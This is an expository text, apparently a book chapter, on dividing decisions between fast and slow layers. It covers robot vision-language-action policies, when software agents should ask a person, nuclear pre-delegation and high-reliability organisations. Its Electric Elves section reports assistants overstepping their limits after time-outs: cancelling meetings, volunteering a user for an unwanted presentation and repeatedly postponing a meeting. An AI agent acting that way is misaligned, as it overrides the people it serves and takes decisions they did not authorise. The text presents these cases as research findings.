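*Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (Zou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures what the slow and fast models each contribute. An Astribot robot had to pick up a cup, fill it with popcorn and put it back on the table. The paper compares the slow model alone, the slow and fast models together, and π0, an existing robot model whose slow and fast parts run in step.

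| Version | Updates per second | Success with the cup in familiar places | Success with the cup in new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model alone | 3.3 | 11 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| π0 | 12.5 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Slow and fast models together | 32.3 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 10 |

When the cup was in a new place, the slow model alone picked it up in 7 of 10 attempts, and π0 in 2 of 10. The slow model then had trouble grasping the scoop and pouring the popcorn, which need finer movements. The combined system picked up the cup in 5 of 10 attempts and completed the task in all 5. The developers ran these tests on their own product, and a difference of one trial in 20 between the combined system and π0 means little. The results with new cup positions favour the combination more clearly, though each system had only ten attempts.

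#### How fast the robot really reacts

The number of updates per second can overstate how quickly a robot reacts. These models usually plan a batch of movements and carry out several before looking again. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) gives the average reaction time as

reaction time = time to compute an update + half the time between updates

In Yang and colleagues' system, the fast model takes about 27 milliseconds to compute an update, and each movement lasts 50 milliseconds. If the robot makes ten movements between updates, its average reaction time is about 277 milliseconds, 250 of which it spends waiting for the next observation. If it updates after every movement, the average falls to about 52 milliseconds.

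Updating that often made the robot keep changing course, because each new plan differed a little from the one before, and success in simulation fell from 95.5% to 91.4%. When Yang and colleagues blended each new plan with the unfinished part of the last one, so that consecutive decisions agreed, success rose to 97.1%.

A robot must also either pause or keep moving while it waits for a model's output. *VLALagBench* (2026) compared pausing with continuing the earlier plan in a simulated task with a moving target and a delay of 200 milliseconds. Continuing raised the success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% for one model and from 57% to 92% for another. The benefit varied because some models handle old observations better and others handle pauses better.

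Another way to avoid the wait is to have the slow model do its work before the task begins. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested robots that run code written in advance by a vision-language model. These robots finished their tasks in 31 to 35 seconds, compared with 43 to 327 seconds for designs that consulted the model during the task. The code worked far better when it checked camera images and object positions as it ran than when it followed a fixed plan. The if-then rules for card payments are a simpler example of work done in advance.

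### When the slow model's instruction is out of date

A fast model that never waits for the slow one will often act on an old instruction. Yang and colleagues measured the effect by making the slow model update less often. Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026), in *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, ran a similar test on a different system. Both groups used simulated object-handling tasks, then retrained the fast model to expect old instructions. The table gives their success rates.

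| Time between slow updates | Yang and colleagues, usual training | Yang and colleagues, retrained | Dey and colleagues, usual training | Dey and colleagues, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tested | 97.5% | not reported | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| 1 second | 82.9% | 95.9% | 4.8% | 82.0% |
| 2 seconds | 61.4% | 95.5% | 2.0% | 81.8% |

With the usual training, a two-second gap between updates ruined one system's performance and badly degraded the other's. The fast model had been trained only on instructions that matched the current scene, so it treated old ones as current. The fast model that Dey and colleagues used received up-to-date camera images throughout, yet it still failed 98% of the time at the slowest update rate.

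Both teams retrained the fast model on current images paired with older output from the slow model, so that it learned which to rely on when they disagreed. They also gave it the age of that output. Yang and colleagues added changes one at a time. With two seconds between updates, training with old output alone raised success from 61.4% to 91.8%. Adding the output's age raised it to 92.9%, and blanking out parts of the old images during training raised it to 95.5%.

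Most of the drop in performance therefore came from a mismatch between training and use, rather than from information the robot no longer had. Training still has to cover the delays that occur in practice. When Dey and colleagues trained a model only on delays of up to 8 time steps, it succeeded 5% of the time with two seconds between updates. The version in the table was trained on delays of up to 40 steps. Figure also trained Helix with a time gap between its two models that matched the gap on the real robot.

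In Van Zandt's terms, the correlation b between old and new information stays high for some facts and falls quickly for others. The object the robot should pick up is usually the same two seconds later, but its hand has usually moved. The split works when the slow model supplies the facts that stay current and the fast model observes the quickly changing ones directly.

Dey and colleagues also moved the target by 5 centimetres just as the robot was about to reach it. Their system succeeded in 51.5% of these trials, compared with 9.5% for a similarly sized π0-style model that ran its slow and fast parts in sequence. Without the disturbance, the rates were 89.4% and 83.2%. In another test, the robot had to grasp a rolling object that had been knocked off course, and the rates were 44.7% and 12.7%. Separating the layers helped a great deal with these disturbances, but the robot still failed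 about half the time.

More frequent observation is not enough to deal with changes during a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested robot models in scenes that changed mid-task and varied how many movements each model made between observations. Scene changes lowered the success rate of one model, Fast-WAM, by 20 percentage points when it observed the scene after every 2 movements and by 18 points when it did so after every 16.

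The fast layer can sometimes correct an old command by calculation. *AsyncShield* (2026) describes a mobile robot that takes directions from a large model on a remote server. The robot records its recent positions, so when a command arrives late, it can look up where it was when the model made the decision. If the command was to go two metres forward and the robot has since covered half a metre, the corrected command is to go another metre and a half. A small local model then balances following the corrected command against avoiding obstacles.

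None of these methods helps much if the task has changed. In the tests with moved objects, the instruction stayed valid and only the target's position changed. If someone asks for a different cup, the fast model will keep reaching for the first one until the slow model's next update. Yang and colleagues found a related fault in their robot, which kept handling objects even when its instructions did not fit the scene. They added a check in the slow model that freezes the robot when it detects such a mismatch. This veto depends on the slow model, so it may come too late to stop a movement that takes less time than one slow update.

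## When an agent should act and when it should wait for a person

An AI agent that is unsure about a decision can act on what it knows or pass the decision to a person and wait. Suppose the agent errs 20% of the time and the person 5%, an error costs $100, and each minute of waiting costs $2. Acting costs $20 on average. Asking costs $5 plus $2 a minute, so asking is cheaper only if the average wait is below 7.5 minutes.

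The bank made the same comparison between its layers, but it knew how long each layer would take. An agent that messages someone doesn't know when the answer will come, or whether the person has seen the question.

An early treatment of the choice left this uncertainty out of the calculation. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. It estimated the probability p that the user wanted this. If a wanted appointment brings a benefit b and an unwanted one does harm h, acting is better than doing nothing when

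p > h / (h + b)

If the benefit is three times the harm, the program should act whenever p is above 25%. LookOut could also ask the user when it was unsure. If the user didn't answer, it waited for a time that depended on p, then apologised and disappeared. The user lost little, because they could still make the appointment by hand.

### Assistants that waited too long or not long enough

Waiting does more harm when other people need the decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each assistant could reschedule its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. When a user was running late, the assistant had to decide what to tell the others. The user usually knew best but could not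 always be reached.

The first version of the assistant learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices, one for what to do and one for when to ask. When it had to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant acted alone. Performance improved, but the assistants made some serious mistakes once they were running around the clock.

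Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a five-minute time-out. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director after learning an overly general rule from its examples. It also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time-out. Another assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

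When the time limit expired, the decision went back to the assistant, even if its judgment was likely to be poor. A single limit was also unlikely to suit every situation. The researchers estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation.

### Plans that take control back

Scerri and colleagues replaced the choice between asking and acting with a plan made of several steps. A *transfer of control* passes a particular decision from one layer to another, and a plan can contain several, each with its own time limit. The simplest such plan is to ask the person, wait until time T, and then act. Its expected value, if the quality of each party's decisions stays constant, is

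value = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × (Q_person − W(t)) dt + (1 − P(T)) × (Q_agent − W(T))

- p(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t, and P(T) is the probability that it has arrived by time T.
- Q_person and Q_agent are the expected values of a decision by each, after allowing for mistakes.
- W(t) is the total cost of having waited until time t.

The first part covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide. In the full model, the quality of decisions can also change over time, since an agent may learn more while it waits.

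Whether the agent should ever take control back depends on how the cost of waiting grows. Suppose the person takes five minutes on average and is equally likely to answer in any minute, however long the agent has waited. At $2 a minute, asking costs $15 and acting costs $20, so the agent should ask. After ten minutes of silence, the expected further wait is still five minutes and the two costs are unchanged, so the agent should keep waiting. Scerri and colleagues showed that this holds generally when the chance of an answer stays constant and the cost of waiting does not accelerate.

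Deadlines change the result. If a meeting starts in ten minutes and each minute of delay costs $20 because other people are waiting, the expected costs are as follows.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $20.00 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | $27.18 |
| Ask, then act after 10 minutes | $15.68 |

The person fails to answer within ten minutes only 13.5% of the time, but those cases do enough harm to make unlimited waiting the worst plan. An agent that asks with a time limit keeps most of the benefit of the person's judgment and avoids the worst delays.

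#### Buying time

An agent may also be able to move the deadline. An assistant could postpone the meeting by ten minutes, during which waiting would again cost $2 a minute. If no answer has come when the meeting is due to start, acting costs $20, while waiting up to ten more minutes and then acting costs $15.68. Postponing is therefore worthwhile if it costs the other participants less than $4.32.

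The benefit of postponing depends on how quickly the person usually responds. If the average response took an hour, waiting ten more minutes and then acting would cost about $36, so the agent should not postpone even if postponing were free. If the person nearly always answered within a minute, the agent would rarely reach the deadline. In Scerri and colleagues' model, too, postponing was most useful when the chance of a response was neither very high nor very low.

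Repeated postponements also become more annoying. In the revised assistants, the penalty for each postponement therefore depended on how many had come before, and a fourth was effectively ruled out. This made a single long delay better than many short ones, which dealt with the fault that had caused the 50 postponements.

#### How the revised assistants performed

The researchers calculated the value of several plans for different meetings and locations. The user participated actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones. Higher values are better, and the units are arbitrary.

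| Meeting and user's location | Act alone | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking had a much higher value than acting alone when the user was nearby, but it had no advantage when the user was away from a large meeting. Asking and waiting indefinitely had a large negative value in every case, partly because the penalty for waiting grows exponentially in the model.

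No single plan suited every case, so the revised assistants chose their next step based on the time left and the user's location. Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes on their own. None of the serious mistakes recurred. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

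This evidence comes from a research group that used its own system and compared one period with another instead of running both versions side by side. Some users also adapted to their assistants by arriving a minute or two early, in case the assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

The researchers also varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. As it rose, the assistant planned to ask the user in more situations at first, then in fewer. When the penalty was low, mistakes about attendance did little harm, so the assistant could decide alone. When it was very high, the assistant could not risk a slow reply. In separate tests with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and randomly chosen penalties, the best plan included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. If the penalty for waiting was very low, however, it was usually best to pass the decision to the most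 accurate decision-maker and leave it there.

### When many agents ask the same person

The model plans for one decision at a time. Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that a user who is passed many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe later applied transfers of control to many drones and a few people in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (2004).

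A simple queue shows how much the number of agents matters. Suppose each agent from the first example asks one question an hour, and an answer takes 2.5 minutes on average, so the person can answer at most 24 an hour. If questions arrive at random and answering times also vary at random, the average wait with N agents, including the answer itself, is

wait = 60 / (24 − N) minutes

| Agents | Share of the person's time spent answering | Average wait | Cost of asking |
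|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 4.3 minutes | $13.57 |
| 16 | 67% | 7.5 minutes | $20.00 |
| 20 | 83% | 15 minutes | $35.00 |
| 23 | 96% | 60 minutes | $125.00 |

With 10 agents, an agent loses less by asking a person than by acting alone, but with 20 it loses much more by asking, even though neither the agents nor the person has become better or worse at making the decision. Agents that compare these losses will start to decide more questions themselves. Adding agents therefore moves authority down to them without anyone deciding that it should.

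The agents will also ask too often if each considers only its own wait. Asking saves an agent money until there are 16 questions an hour, when it costs as much as acting. The person then spends 40 minutes of every hour answering, and the combined cost is the same as if nobody had asked. The total saving is greatest, at $64 an hour, when the agents ask about ten questions an hour. Each question beyond that costs the agents behind it more in delay than it saves the agent that asked.

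With 20 agents, about half the questions should therefore go to the person. These should be the ones where the person's judgment adds most, so someone has to set a threshold. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow rules for passing cases to staff. The company can deliberately shift authority by adjusting the thresholds when staffing is tight.

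### Searching before asking

An agent may be able to find the missing information without asking anyone. Wang and colleagues give the example of agents that compare suppliers for a purchasing manager. One agent does not know the longest delivery time the manager will accept, but that limit may be in the records of earlier orders.

In each period of the model, the agent can search the records for the answer it needs or continue with work that does not depend on that answer, such as calculating the full cost of each offer, but it may not guess. It can also send the manager a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

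Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

where p is the initial probability that the answer is in the records, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 4% after four.

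Suppose the agent has finished its other work and has already sent its manager a question. Each period of delay counts as a loss of 1, as does the manager's time to answer, and the manager is available half the time. A successful search makes the manager's answer unnecessary and avoids an average wait of two periods, saving 3 in total. If a search counts as a loss of 0.1, the agent should keep searching while the chance of success is above 3.3%, which means giving up after five failures.

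The best time to send the question depends on the penalty for interrupting the manager. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. The agent should ask after one failed search if the penalty is 3, and after three if it is 8.

#### Why an agent with other work may ask earlier

Wang and colleagues showed that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask its question sooner than to put it off. The table compares searching first with asking first when an interruption costs 1, the answer is in the records half the time, and a single search always finds it if it is there. The other costs are as before, and an agent that asks first still searches if the manager is unavailable.

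| Agent's other work | Expected cost of searching first | Expected cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search before asking the manager, because searching takes no time from anything else. If the agent has other work, it should ask first, because a search would delay that work by one period, whereas it can keep working while it waits for the manager's answer. With this change, the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

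The difference in cost is small, and with these numbers the switch happens only when p is between 0.42 and 0.525. The effect on the manager's workload is more general. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined. How rarely an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of whether it uses people's time well.

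#### Which question to answer first

A manager with several questions waiting could score each one by its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer, and start with the highest. Wang and colleagues proved that no score calculated from each task separately is always optimal.

In their example, the manager is always available, and one search shows whether the records contain the answer. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. The chance that the records contain the answer is 75% for task A, 10% for task B and zero for task C.

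| Tasks waiting | Cost if the manager answers A first | Cost if the manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, the manager should answer A first because it is urgent. If C is also waiting, the manager should answer B before A, even though neither task has changed. If the manager answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 75% chance that A will no longer need an answer, which leaves the manager free for C. If the manager answers A first, B and C will probably both still be waiting.

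Finding the best order for many tasks takes too much computation, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves the problem exactly for every single task and every pair. For each pair, it calculates how much more the two tasks cost when they share a person than when each has its own. It estimates the total cost as

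estimated cost = sum of the costs of single tasks + sum of the extra costs for pairs

and chooses the next step that keeps this estimate lowest. If two agents have finished their other work and neither can find its answer, the extra cost is the smaller of their delay costs multiplied by the average wait for the manager. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a manager who is available half the time, it is 1 × 2 = 2. The policy thus charges each question for the delay it causes others, which the agents in the queue example ignored.

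### Results of the coordinated policy

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks, for which they could calculate the lowest possible cost. The policy's cost was on average 0.07% above that minimum, and at most 1.87% above it. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking the most urgent question first, 31% lower than that of asking in random order, and 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking.

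Those three rules are easy to beat, so a better test of coordination is to compare it with a policy that plans each task just as carefully but ignores the other tasks. The coordinated policy saved only 1.1% on average compared with that policy, though the saving reached 17.4% in one case. In a separate set of simulations, its advantage grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48, so coordination matters most when one person is responsible for many agents.

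The policy needs estimates of how often the person is available and how often searches succeed. Wrong estimates raised its average gap above the optimum to at most 0.74%, but in one case the gap was 10.26%. When the person's availability was underestimated by 0.2, the policy that ignored other tasks did slightly better.

The researchers also ran a case study in which the language model gpt-6.1-sol carried out purchasing tasks. The agents extracted prices, calculated costs and searched packets of documents that included outdated and irrelevant requirements. A scripted person supplied the correct answer when an agent asked. The table gives the average cost over ten sets of four tasks in each setting.

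| Person available | Cost of a search | Coordinated policy | Each task planned alone | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination helped most when the person was rarely available and searching carried a high penalty. In that setting, an agent that considered only its own task never searched, because the expected benefit was too small to justify the penalty. Coordinated agents searched 3.6 times per set of tasks and asked three questions instead of four, because a successful search also freed the person to help another agent.

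The average saving in that setting was 11.2%, close to the 9.4% that the model predicts, but this is weak evidence by itself because the standard deviation was 27.2% across only ten sets. The agents made no mistakes in their 640 supplier choices and always recognised whether a search had succeeded. The case study therefore tested the timing of questions and provides little evidence about agents that misread documents or fail to notice that information is missing.

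### When the person's answer may be wrong

Scerri and colleagues' general model allows for the person to make mistakes, but their meeting-rescheduling program treated any answer from the user as correct. Wang and colleagues also assume that the person is always right. This assumption is reasonable for questions about the person's own wishes, since the purchasing manager, for example, knows best how long a delivery time she will accept, but it is less reasonable for questions of fact, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent.

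In the first example, where the person errs 5% of the time, asking is worthwhile if the wait is shorter than 7.5 minutes. At an error rate of 10%, the limit drops to 5 minutes, and the queue reaches it with 12 agents instead of 16. At 15%, the limit is 2.5 minutes, which is how long the person takes to answer, so asking would save nothing even if nobody else were waiting.

A heavy workload could make a person's answers less accurate as well as slower, and adding agents would then reduce the value of asking for both reasons. How reliably people supervise AI systems in practice therefore matters as much as how quickly they reply. The person's reliability also matters in the off-switch game, a model of when an AI system has reason to let a person stop it.

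An agent that doubts the person's answer could check it against the records, but in Wang and colleagues' model the first answer is final. They suggest that future models could also let the agent act on its best guess and redo the work if the guess was wrong. Asking would then be worth less when mistakes take little work to fix.

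## Fixing authority in advance or moving it during an emergency

An agent can ask a person and wait ten minutes for an answer only if the decision can wait that long. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems where there may be much less time, such as nuclear plants, and argued that some of them need central and local authority at the same time. One of the two main replies to him is that a higher layer can decide beforehand what a lower layer may do in an emergency. The other is that authority can move during the emergency to whoever knows most about it.

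### Perrow's dilemma

In a *tightly coupled* system, one part's failure spreads to others so fast that there is little time to intervene. Perrow reasoned that nobody can improvise under those conditions. Experts have to work out the responses beforehand, and operators have to carry them out at once and without argument, which calls for central authority.

He also considered how failures combine. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* explains that a failure halfway along an assembly line does not interact unexpectedly with failures elsewhere. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts that seem unrelated affect each other in ways that no designer foresaw. A prepared response may then be wrong, and the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of finding out what is happening. They need local authority so that they can investigate and depart from the rules.

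| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Central authority (dams, rail transport) | Both at once (nuclear plants, space missions) |
| Loose coupling | Either works (most manufacturing) | Local authority (universities, mining) |

Perrow developed the argument after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators had been trained not to overfill the system, so they promptly cut back the emergency water that the reactor needed, applying a response prepared for a different problem. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived closed a second valve.

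Perrow concluded that no organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once, so accidents in such systems are inevitable, or "normal". He thought that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. His argument assumes that one layer must hold all the authority over a response, but one layer can write the response while another decides when to use it. An organisation may also be able to work one way on a calm day and another in a crisis.

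### Deciding in advance

*Pre-authorisation* is permission that a higher layer gives a lower layer in advance to act under stated conditions. The higher layer can take weeks to decide, and the lower layer can then act within minutes.

In the invented bank, no layer had both the human team's accuracy and a two-minute response. Suppose the team spends a month writing a rule for when the account comparison may stop all payments through one large service. The rule is wrong 3% of the time in the kinds of emergency the team foresaw and half the time in any other kind. A wrong decision still costs $2 million and each minute of delay $5,000, so with a two-minute response the expected cost is $70,000 in a foreseen emergency and $1,010,000 in an unforeseen one.

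| Share of emergencies foreseen | Rule used in every emergency | Rule used only in foreseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $164,000 | $104,000 |
| 50% | $540,000 | $240,000 |

Before the bank had the rule, its best option was to let the account comparison decide, at a cost of $410,000 per emergency. Using the rule in every emergency is cheaper only if the team foresaw at least 64% of them. The last column assumes that the system can recognise an unfamiliar emergency and go back to deciding without the rule. That ability saves $60,000 per emergency when the team foresaw 90% of them and $300,000 when it foresaw half, so a good rule needs a reliable test of when it does not apply.

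#### Nuclear weapons and the always/never problem

Governments have authorised military officers in advance to use nuclear weapons, an arrangement called *pre-delegation*. It is one response to what the political scientist Peter Feaver named the "always/never" dilemma. An article in War on the Rocks explains that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority gives the order, and never without such an order. If only the president can give it, an attack that kills him or cuts his communications may prevent any retaliation, but allowing other people to give it creates more ways for a launch to happen by mistake.

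President Eisenhower first approved such permissions in the mid-1950s, for defence against aircraft attacking the United States. In May 1957 he authorised broader instructions, and officials then revised the wording until 1960. The government released much of the text four decades later. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how the instructions developed. The permissions depended on the kind of attack, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

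| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas without consulting the president |
| Major attack on US forces abroad | Try to reach the president and, if that was impossible or disaster was too close, strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory |
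| Nuclear attack on the United States | Try to reach the president and, if that failed, retaliate against Soviet territory |

The commander had the most freedom where Eisenhower expected a mistake to do the least harm. He considered the use of nuclear weapons against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter" than other uses. Such an operation could still have been very large. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reports that US war plans provided for thousands of air defence weapons.

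Other limits guarded against particular errors. Commanders could respond only to attacks on "major" forces that were evidently meant to disable those forces, not to "minor" incidents (National Security Archive, 2001). Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or his successor. One condition in the instructions to the head of the bomber force was that prescribed procedures had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States (State Department Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*).

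The equivalent *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. The higher layer could thus regain a veto if communications returned in time, though it could not recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Eisenhower also refused to let senior commanders pass the authority further down without his approval, which limited the risk of misuse. As an invented example, suppose each holder of the authority has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in any year. With seven holders, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 0.07% a year. If each of them authorised seven subordinates, there would be 56 holders and the chance would be about 0.56%. The extra holders would do less to guarantee retaliation than the first seven, because they would be needed only if everyone above them was dead or out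 of contact.

#### When events differ from the plan

Burr describes how Eisenhower tightened the instructions' wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". But for forces overseas, they still did not clearly separate nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet-led troops had overwhelmed US forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without the president. Eisenhower had reservations, but he accepted the risk because he thought Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction.

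His successors kept the instructions largely unchanged, and in October 1962 Kennedy faced a crisis that did not fit the standing plans. He thought the Soviet Union might respond to an American attack on Cuba with a limited strike on American missiles in Turkey. NATO's plans treated an attack there as the start of a general war and called for a nuclear response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered their existing instructions sufficient, but Kennedy overrode their objections and had a special order sent that nobody was to fire those missiles without his approval. He had time to intervene because the crisis developed over days, whereas pre-delegation is meant for crises that develop too quickly for that.

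Later that month, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. The report proved false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. Scott Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. The coincidence was a complex interaction in Perrow's sense, and it affected the information a pre-authorised commander would have had to rely on.

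Secrecy made errors in the instructions harder to find because it excluded people who might have noticed ambiguous wording. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, partly because his Secretary of State feared that allies would learn of them and restrict the use of American weapons.

A state can keep the risk of unauthorised use lower in peacetime by delegating authority only once a crisis has begun. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* suggests that some nuclear states may change their command arrangements in this way. However, the state then has to transfer authority when tension is high and its communications may already be under attack.

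#### Mission command

Eisenhower's instructions fixed both the conditions and the permitted response. Armies often use *mission command* instead, in which the commander fixes the purpose of an operation and subordinates choose the method. Helmuth von Moltke promoted this style as head of the Prussian general staff in the 19th century, and the US Army describes its version in the manual *Mission Command* (2019). A commander might order a battalion to take a bridge so that the rest of the force can cross the river by noon. If the enemy has destroyed the bridge, the battalion's officers still know the purpose and can look for another crossing.

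Mission command therefore handles unforeseen events better than a fixed rule does. It depends on subordinates who understand the purpose and judge well, but even they can lack the wider view. In August 1870, a Prussian division attacked French troops on the heights at Spicheren, believing the French were retreating. Neighbouring units hurried to help without waiting for orders. Together they won but suffered heavy losses, and the battle upset Moltke's plan to trap the French army.

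The purpose of an order can become outdated. If the main force has decided to cross elsewhere, the battalion may fight for a crossing that nobody needs. Nuclear commanders had narrower permissions because improvising could have been catastrophic.

### Moving authority to the person who knows

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that had avoided major accidents despite doing dangerous work under time pressure. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at an electricity company. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described the group's findings in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991).

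On an ordinary day, these organisations followed rank and written procedures. When the tempo rose, as when many aircraft had to land within a short time, decisions passed to the people with the relevant skill and current information. Officers deferred to crew members they outranked. Once the tempo fell, the ordinary hierarchy returned. The carriers also fixed some responses in advance. For dangers such as a fire on deck, the crew had a further set of duties that everyone had rehearsed.

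Air traffic controllers did something similar. When one controller's airspace became crowded, colleagues gathered around the screen to watch for conflicts and offer suggestions. The controller handling the traffic still made the decisions, even if a supervisor was there, because that controller already knew the current situation and explaining it to a superior would have taken time.

An earlier study, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a flight deck could stop operations on seeing a danger. People with a narrow view can safely hold such a veto when an unnecessary stop does little harm. Suppose a needless halt does 1 unit of harm and preventing an accident avoids 1,000 units. By Horvitz's formula, a sailor should call a halt whenever the chance of an accident is above about 0.1%. Deciding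 how to resume still requires the wider view and remains with more senior people.

#### Incident command

Fire services need a structure that can grow within hours from one crew to thousands of people from several agencies. They developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s to fight wildfires in California (Nash, *The Incident Command System*). The first officer to arrive takes command. As the fire grows, the commander can add sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance, and a more senior officer can take over after a briefing.

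Bigley and Roberts (2001), in an earlier paper also called *The Incident Command System*, studied how one fire department used the system. They found that authority could move without a formal change of command. A firefighter who knew about a particular hazard, such as a chemical leak, could temporarily direct that part of the work, even with higher-ranking officers present. People also switched roles as the incident changed, and commanders could abandon a failing approach and reorganise around a new one.

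Firefighters could improvise by adapting a routine or using a tool in an unusual way, but they had to keep their actions compatible with everyone else's. Briefings and regular reports showed each person the part of the incident that concerned them and how it fitted with the rest. The formal hierarchy kept one person responsible for the whole incident, which made it safer for others to take temporary charge of parts of it.

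#### Why critics doubt the findings

These studies are evidence against Perrow's claim that the two structures can't coexist, since the researchers watched people move between them. They are weaker evidence that moving authority prevents accidents. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations for their good safety records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. If organisations with many accidents also let authority move, the practice could not explain the difference in safety records. Bigley and Roberts studied only one department and did not measure whether incidents went better when authority moved.

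Critics also question whether carriers and air traffic control fully face Perrow's dilemma. Perrow himself thought that separate flight corridors and other changes had made the air traffic system simpler and less tightly coupled. A controller can hold aircraft on the ground, and a carrier can send a landing aircraft around again if the aircraft has enough fuel, whereas operators at a damaged reactor can't postpone the heat it produces.

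Carriers have other advantages that many organisations lack. Their crews practise the same operations constantly, can see many of the hazards directly, and share strong reasons to avoid a crash. They also have spare staff, who can watch for one another's mistakes. A company that copied the deference to expertise without the training and extra people might end up confused about who was in charge.

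Sagan tested the optimistic view on the US nuclear forces, which had strict discipline, heavy training and many backup systems. He found a series of near-accidents and false warnings, some of which the safety measures had helped to cause, as the test tape did in New Jersey. His cases show that an organisation can look highly reliable while serious faults remain hidden, but not how often moving authority would have helped. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* reviews the dispute and credits the Berkeley group with giving new energy to close observation of normal work in dangerous organisations.

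### Firms in a recession

A recession moves far more slowly than a reactor accident, but it affects thousands of firms at once, so researchers can compare them. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) examined whether firms whose plant managers already had more authority did better in the Great Recession.

The "localist" view favours decentralisation in a crisis because conditions change quickly, which makes a plant manager's knowledge more valuable. The "centralist" view favours centralisation because a crisis calls for painful and coordinated decisions, such as closing a plant, which its manager may resist. The Economist Intelligence Unit advised managers to decentralise in June 2009 and to centralise that December.

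A small model combines the two views. Headquarters can pay a cost C to watch early results and correct a manager who has put his own interests before profit. The gain from central control is

gain = P × (1 − α) × k − C

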